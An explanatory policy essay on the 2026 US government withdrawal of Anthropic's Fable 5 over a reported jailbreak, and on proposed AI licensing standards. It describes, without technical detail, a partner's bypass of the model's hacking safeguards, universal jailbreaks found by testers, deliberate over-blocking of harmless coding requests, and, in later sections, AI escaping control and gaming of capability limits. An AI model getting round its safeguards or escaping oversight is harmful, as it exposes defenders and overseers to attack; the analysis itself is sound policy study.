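President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) ruled out using any of this to authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

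Neither the tests nor the framework was ready a week later, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to block the model's dangerous hacking abilities.

The two sides disagree about whether the government had accepted the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable and had approved it, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials complained that Anthropic had not waited for a clearinghouse that could have signed off on the model. But the executive order's clearinghouse was for coordinating fixes for software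 flaws, and the order did not assign anyone to approve models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next two days. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also raised concerns. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, without explaining the threat. Shortly before 5.30 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter forbidding Anthropic to give either version to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night.

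On 26 June Lutnick let a list of US organisations use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public got it back the next day.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks added that it was hard to call a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious, and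 that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Other officials put more weight on Anthropic's attitude than on the jailbreak. One accused the company of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had given no details in their first call.

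Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said this kind of letter did not require such a review.

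The government has not published that evaluation. According to Reuters, Lutnick cited in his letter an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. That is a legal ground for export controls, but it doesn't establish what the jailbreak allowed anyone to do. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for the technical evidence in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. No public document answers those questions.

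CAISI's opinion is known only from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the experts whom Kessler credited with assessing models thought well of the safeguards that the government had judged inadequate. CAISI could have confirmed or corrected Anthropic's account, but officials had told it to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

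The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Others saw the order as part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied this. Better protection against jailbreaks would not have resolved either problem.

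### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, called the jailbreak narrow. The company wrote that it had seen the technique find only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could also find.

Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable. It also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

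The later account makes the safeguards look worse. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities that Fable is supposed to block, so the safeguards had failed at something they were meant to do, even if an attacker gained nothing from it. Sacks and Anthropic were partly judging different things, since he was concerned that someone had bypassed the safeguards, while Anthropic was concerned with what they had obtained by doing so.

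On the second point, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter that asked for the controls to be lifted and named several other models that could do similar work. FOX Business reported that the technique had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, but no one has published evidence for that. The government may have had classified evidence, though it let Fable return after a fix that targeted only the reported technique.

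### Why no model resists every jailbreak

A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, so it will misjudge some requests unlike any it has seen. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, explains that more and better examples make the line between refusing and answering more accurate, but that attackers can still find places where it is wrong. Developers add classifiers so that an attacker has to fool several systems at once, but the classifiers also learn from examples and have the same weakness.

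Recent tests show how quickly the odds of a jailbreak can change. By January 2026 Anthropic had put one set of defences through 198,000 attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 1 in 66,000, but only for attacks like those the testers tried. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method that needs no access to a model's inner workings. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Before Fable's launch, the institute also got past some of the model's safeguards within hours, though Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

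Developers therefore can't meet a "no jailbreaks" standard with current techniques and still have a useful model. Nobody could verify that a model met the standard either, since passing a test shows only that the model resisted the attacks someone thought to try. A developer could come much closer by having the model refuse every question about software, but few customers would want such a model.

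### Did the government demand perfection?

Sacks described a demand that Anthropic fix one known bypass or withdraw the model until it had. No official is on record as asking for a model without jailbreaks. The government eventually accepted a fix that did not work every time, while Anthropic was still saying publicly that it expected more jailbreaks. If officials had insisted on perfect resistance, they would have kept Fable off the market.

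The demand was still close to impossible as Anthropic received it. Retraining and testing a classifier took the company most of the following two and a half weeks, so in 90 minutes it could only withdraw the model. Testers find narrow jailbreaks in every leading model. If a model had to go offline after each report until its maker fixed the problem, it would seldom be available. Under that rule, Anthropic's warning is mostly right, although it went too far in predicting a halt to "all new model deployments". An administration official told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos counted as threats. In June that exempted everything else on the market, but the warning would come true as other companies caught up.

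According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official set a different condition, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. This is reasonable to want before a powerful hacking tool spreads, but Anthropic had no way to meet the condition, even with a better classifier, because it depended on work by federal agencies.

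### The remedy and the safety margin

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well Fable resists other techniques.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. If those tests are right, the fix mostly changed which model did the work and probably didn't make anyone safer from this technique.

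The fix also made Fable worse at ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. Even a low rate matters, because almost all requests are harmless. If 100 of every million requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99 percent of those and flags 1 percent of the rest would stop 99 attackers' requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

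Fable was already refusing many harmless requests by design. Anthropic sorts security work into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, low-risk work that both do, and benign tasks. It wants to block everything in the first two groups. Since a classifier cannot identify those requests perfectly, Anthropic sets it to also block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

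The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only material in the margin, which Anthropic would have been willing to provide if it could have told good requests from bad. The company says the jailbreaks of Fable reported by the end of June were of this kind. On that view, the margin worked as intended in the Amazon case, and the government ordered the model's withdrawal because someone had reached the margin. Anthropic then had to block more harmless work, and a larger margin gives testers more trivial ways to "break" the model. If officials treat every breach as a failure, companies will keep widening the margin.

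Much of the harm falls on people who defend computer systems. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Alex Stamos, another security executive, argued that a firm cannot build a product for its customers on a model that only approved users may use, and that such firms would turn to Chinese models instead. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a blog post that quotes him at length, accepts much of his criticism but calls his prediction about Chinese models overstated, and predicts that the safeguards will become less obstructive with time. Moussouris and Stamos both work for companies that the restrictions affect. Attackers lose less, because they can use any model that works, including ones anybody can download and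 run without safeguards.

### Grading jailbreaks instead of forbidding them

Soon after Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CNAS had proposed its own criteria on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. The two lists overlap a good deal:

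| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
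| Does it work beyond a single reply? | No separate score | Depth: one reply, a conversation or a long task |

Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on each of the four axes and adds up the scores to get a level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

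Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious because it would have given attackers a way into a vast number of systems. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects it.

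Measuring what an attacker gains is sensible and much better than counting any jailbreak as a failure. But it makes the scale a comparator standard with a moving baseline. Each time companies release stronger models, more hacking ability counts as already available, so the same jailbreak gets a lower score. A dangerous ability could score CJS-0 because several companies had failed to restrict it. Medical devices drifted similarly when each new mesh only had to match the last one.

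The draft is also convenient for Anthropic. By the company's own account, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so it would be rated CJS-0. The rule against lowering a level does not prevent an unduly low rating, because a company can score the capability gain as zero at the start. That judgement depends on testing many models and deciding what counts as an equivalent result, and the developer of the jailbroken model has a large stake in the answer. Anthropic's partners in drafting the scale also make or sell AI models.

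CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and match the response to the risk. Government scorers can have their own motives, as the dispute over this order shows, but they do not lose sales when a score is high. The two proposals would work well together, with companies helping to write the criteria and someone else applying them.

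Neither proposal sets the score at which a company must withdraw a model, so neither yet replaces the missing standard. Anthropic promises only to start work on countermeasures immediately when a jailbreak falls in the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to devastate a power grid. CNAS lists cutting off public access as a possible response but doesn't tie it to a score. With either scale, Anthropic and the White House could have agreed on how bad the Amazon jailbreak was and still disagreed about whether Fable should stay online.

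### Approval without published rules

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly on 26 June but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the public got the model the next day. The request delayed the public release by about two weeks, but customers did not suddenly lose a product they were already using.

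Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. The White House showed it to selected companies on 4 August but declined to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, and its technical threshold is classified. In September, Axios reported that even the companies that had taken part were essentially relying on memory for its contents.

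There is a case for some of this secrecy. Publishing the hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it, and might show foreign governments what worries American officials most. Developers can also ask the government whether a particular model is covered. These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but hardly to the rules on who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

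Critics from opposite political camps called the result licensing in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate but warned that a president could use such a power to favour allies. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor, in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, that he expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's approach. Anthropic did not object to licensing itself. Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism, and members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

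The administration says the framework is voluntary, as the executive order requires. Yet when Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight is unlikely to risk declining.

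The rules are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently or change them from one model to the next. The public knows little more about the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 decisions than the dates of approval.

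## Proposed AI licences: how much proof of safety to require

When the US government withdrew Fable 5, no law specified what Anthropic had to prove to get the model back. Legislators, company heads and campaigners have proposed rules that would set such a standard. Some would require a developer to have a licence before training or releasing a powerful model, which it would get only once officials or auditors accepted that the model was safe enough.

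A licensing law needs two thresholds, one for which models it covers and one for what their developers must show. Coverage usually depends on the computing power used in training, the developer's size or the model's abilities. It is fairly easy to settle, because a company can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. How much proof of safety to require is much harder to settle, and proposals range from publishing a plan to convincing most of the world's scientists.

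### California and New York

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. New York legislators later passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. Both bills changed substantially after they were introduced.

| Bill or law | Models covered | What the developer must do |
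|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, mid-2024 | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Adopt a safety plan that gives "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | The same | Take "reasonable care" to prevent such a risk |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
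| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Not release a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
| RAISE Act, final text | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 |

"Reasonable assurance" is about the model, while "reasonable care" is about the developer's conduct. Suppose a company has run every test that experts know of and still cannot tell whether its model would help a terrorist. The bill's earlier wording required reasonable assurance, so the company would have had to hold the model back. The later wording required reasonable care, so the company would have had a good defence in court, although the bill still barred release if the risk was unreasonable.

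The earlier wording required reasonable assurance, which the bill said did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In 2024 most developers could probably have met this standard by showing that their models were too weak to help with a catastrophe. By August 2026 OpenAI could no longer have used that argument for Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. A standard can therefore become impossible to meet as the product improves, even if its wording stays the same.

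SB 1047 would have made companies that let anyone download their models partly responsible for versions that other people had modified, even though a developer cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. The final bill limited this by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because of the first threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

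A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which any large developer can obey. A company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But each company chooses its own standard, so a cautious developer that makes strict promises has more ways to break the law than a careless one that makes few.

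New York's legislature passed a bill banning unreasonable risk in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace the ban with disclosure rules close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, will not let the state stop a release.

### A federal power to block

On 10 June 2026, two days before the government withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic published a plan for a federal gate. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. They would then have to "show how those risks have been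 mitigated" (Anthropic, 2026), and a government agency could block or delay a release.

A developer can show that it has mitigated a risk without showing that little risk remains, so how strict this gate would be depends on the agency.

Proposals in Washington differed over how much power the agency should have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one federal framework under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Understaffing at the centre could therefore let models out without a completed evaluation, whereas at the FDA it would delay approvals.

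Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September senators were negotiating a stronger draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. A House draft from June would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal standard were weak, states could not make up for it in the meantime.

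At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for a federal AI law in an essay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the essay and answers it point by point. Under these principles, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Licensed outsiders or officials would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block any release, training or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal law, and he thinks that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

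Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions. In June, such a process might have required officials to give Anthropic their reasons and a way to appeal, but it would not have defined how much risk was unacceptable. Lifland, a forecaster at the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

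Whether a developer could meet this standard today depends on how strict officials are. Officials could quietly accept a little more risk each year and still call it acceptable, and nobody outside could measure the change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, which could at least put the criteria in writing. But the EU also relied on standards bodies, and had to postpone its rules when those bodies were late.

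Another of Amodei's principles requires no proof of safety. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. The aim is to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow. Any company could comply, and an inspector with access to its computers could check that it had. But a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none significant by itself.

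Lifland estimated that the wait, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait. If that wait lasted, the delays under the same model would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges, but they suggest that a rule everyone can meet may gain little time.

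### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could pass each limit only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

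A week earlier their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure such limits. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Testers can then give it text it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that really came next. Over N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

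and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, so a limit would forbid developers to go below some value.

Perplexity can serve only as the first kind of threshold, because it shows that a model has reached a limit but not whether the safeguards are sufficient. Pachocki would have companies stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Until someone defines that milestone, OpenAI's plan has a fairly exact measure of capability but no measure of safety, and nobody can say whether a developer could reach the milestone.

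Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But he wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and stressed that it is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

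Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. This is the worst possible score, but the model could still do advanced mathematics.

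A less obvious version would also work. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the company makes the model assign each of those tokens a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. That adds about 0.5 to the average loss and multiplies the perplexity by 1.65, but hardly affects what the model can do.

Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch crude tricks. They are less sure that auditors would catch changes that also have legitimate uses, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. A company could also spend the pause inventing better training methods and use them all as soon as the limit moved. They still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki had not named one. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a safety case.

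### Safety cases

OpenAI hopes to eventually write safety cases (arguments that a system is safe) for its training runs. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Under a licence based on safety cases, an AI developer would write one for each powerful model, and outside auditors would decide whether it was convincing.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a model is safe into four groups. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it behaves well even when it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. Inability was the easiest argument to support, but developers can no longer use it for strong models. OpenAI had to rely on controls and good behaviour for Astra, and the controls had known gaps.

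Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". If so, a strict auditor would reject every such model. But Westover expects auditors to end up approving dangerous models, because the arguments will be complicated and controversial and the pressure to continue will be great. The companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

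In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished preparing the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the document had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Auditors could certainly make mistakes about an AI model, since engineers made them about fuel pipes and hot air ducts, which they understood well.

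Westover also objects that this kind of gate acts too late. Thieves could steal a company's research while auditors were reviewing its next product, and the company might not be able to stop as quickly as it had planned. This objection would support slowing down earlier even if safety cases were reliable.

### A one-in-a-million limit

A regulator could replace words such as "unacceptable" with a number, for example by requiring each developer to show that its models have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year.

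How strict the limit is depends on what counts as a catastrophe. It allows an average of one death a year if a catastrophe means an event that kills a million people, but 8,000 a year if it means the death of all 8 billion people alive. In the second case, most people would also count the loss of everyone who might have lived later. The limit also applies to each developer separately, so ten developers could together create ten times the risk.

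A company's safety record cannot show that its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 million years without a catastrophe. Five companies that have each offered powerful models for four years without one have a combined record of 20 years, which shows only that the yearly chance per company is below about 15 percent. Even that assumes that next year's models will be no more dangerous than the old ones.

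Engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon that could kill a million people. To succeed, a group must get past the safeguards and then make and use the weapon. In Anthropic's tests of one set of defences, the estimated chance that an attack yields a universal jailbreak was below about 1 in 66,000. If each group makes one attack, the yearly risk stays under one in a million as long as no more than about 1 in 150 of the groups that get through go on to succeed.

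But a determined group will keep trying. If each group makes 1,000 attacks, its chance of getting through could be as high as 1.5 percent, and at most about 1 in 150,000 of the groups that get through could be allowed to succeed. Nobody has data on terrorists that could support such a figure. Real attackers may also be cleverer than the testers. This calculation covers only one danger. Another is an AI escaping human control, for which there is no list of past attempts to count.

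Evidence can refute the claim more easily than it can support it. A catastrophe in the first ten years would almost certainly show that the developer was wrong, because it would have had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening if the limit had been met. But that evidence would come far too late. Tests of single steps are more useful because they can reveal an error before anyone dies. If a developer's calculation assumes that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attacks and it fails twice in the first hundred, the calculation is wrong.

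Researchers' opinions would not help a developer show a regulator that it had met the limit, either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, within 100 years was 5 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 5 in 10,000 a year, or 500 times the limit. These estimates were guesses, and many respondents gave much lower figures.

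The limit therefore cannot be verified at present. Companies will probably respond with a calculation that arrives at the required number, much as Boeing's analysis of MCAS passed with the help of a doubtful factor of 1 in 1,000. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a more modest use for such numbers. Companies and regulators would decide how much risk they accept, use that to choose which dangerous abilities should trigger safeguards, and base decisions mainly on tests for those abilities until risk estimates improve.

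### Scientific consensus and the case for a ban

The strictest proposal is a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people soon signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

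No developer could meet this condition today, and none could meet it alone, because it depends on what other people believe. The statement does not specify who decides when a consensus exists. Its supporters do not see developers' inability to meet the condition as a defect, because they think the rule should work as a ban on building superintelligence until someone can show it to be safe.

The argument starts with who bears the risk. A patient in a drug trial agrees to take part, and a worker can leave a dangerous job, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control. If its builders cannot explain to other experts why it will be safe, that is itself a reason to doubt its safety. A product delayed by mistake can still be released later, but a mistaken approval that led to human extinction could not be reversed. Lifland argues that the world should not develop AI that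 could end human life "until we know with high confidence" how to build it safely.

The argument also has an arithmetical side. Let p be the chance of disaster if developers go ahead now, q the chance if they wait, L the loss in a disaster and D the cost of waiting. Waiting is better if

(p − q) × L > D

If waiting would cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would save, on average, 320 million of the world's 8 billion lives. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine, the world could wait 32 years before the deaths caused by the delay equalled the lives saved. People who think that waiting would hardly reduce the risk, or that the risk is already tiny, will arrive at a much shorter wait.

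In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little. She says a clumsy law would most likely slow development by accident, which in her view is close to what the world needs anyway. She also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because society would not forget about something so valuable.

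*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) disputes that last point. It argues that AI has advanced quickly because of heavy investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips, and superintelligence might never arrive, which the writer considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a delay could become permanent, D is enormous and can reverse the result of the calculation. Investors might plausibly stay away for a year or two, but it is harder to believe that every country would permanently give up such a profitable technology once most scientists agreed that it was safe.

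California has tried this kind of rule with nuclear power. In 1976 it barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. No power company could meet that condition by itself, and for decades the state approved no new plants. Legislators had set the condition openly, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The result suited people who thought nuclear power should wait for a solution to the waste problem. It did less for public health, because the law still allowed gas plants, which pollute the air.

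### An open ban or a hidden one

Many people who accept the case for a ban would still want legislators to call it a ban. A legislature that votes to prohibit superintelligence has to defend that choice, and voters can reverse it. If it votes for a licence that requires "proof of safety", some members may think they are voting for tests and others for a ban, and the officials who run the licence then have to decide which it is. The Delaney Clause banned even trivial risks, and FDA officials spent years looking for ways around its wording until a court stopped them.

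Companies would also look for ways around a hidden ban. They could train models just below the computing threshold and improve them afterwards. If the gate applied only to releases, they could keep their strongest models inside the company and use them to build better ones, which is why Amodei wants to cover internal use. Companies would be tempted to evade an open ban too, but inspectors would at least know that no such models should exist.

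This criticism doesn't apply to the 2025 statement, which explicitly proposes a prohibition. It applies more strongly to safety cases and one-in-a-million limits if their supporters privately hope that nobody will pass. Westover wants development to slow down but opposes a gate based on safety cases, because it would probably let dangerous models through. An impossible standard works as a ban only if the people who enforce it keep refusing some of the richest companies in the world for years. Larsen and colleagues prefer limits that an inspector can check, such as a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

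Even a cap needs careful drafting. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what slowing frontier AI development would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works it out soon. He also thinks a complete halt could leave the world resuming development later from a worse position.

The most serious objection is that other developers would carry on. A ban in California would mostly move the work to another state, and an American ban would leave China free to continue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes that safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland would stop until someone showed that AI could be made safe,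 whereas Amodei's position puts the burden of proof on those who say it can't be.

Amodei also writes that nobody can reduce the risks to "precisely zero", but that good choices can make them very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

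One answer that defenders of a ban give about China is that Chinese companies learn partly from American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American models were weaker, Chinese developers would gain less by training on their answers, and spies would have less to steal. This would slow China down but not stop it, because China has capable researchers of its own.

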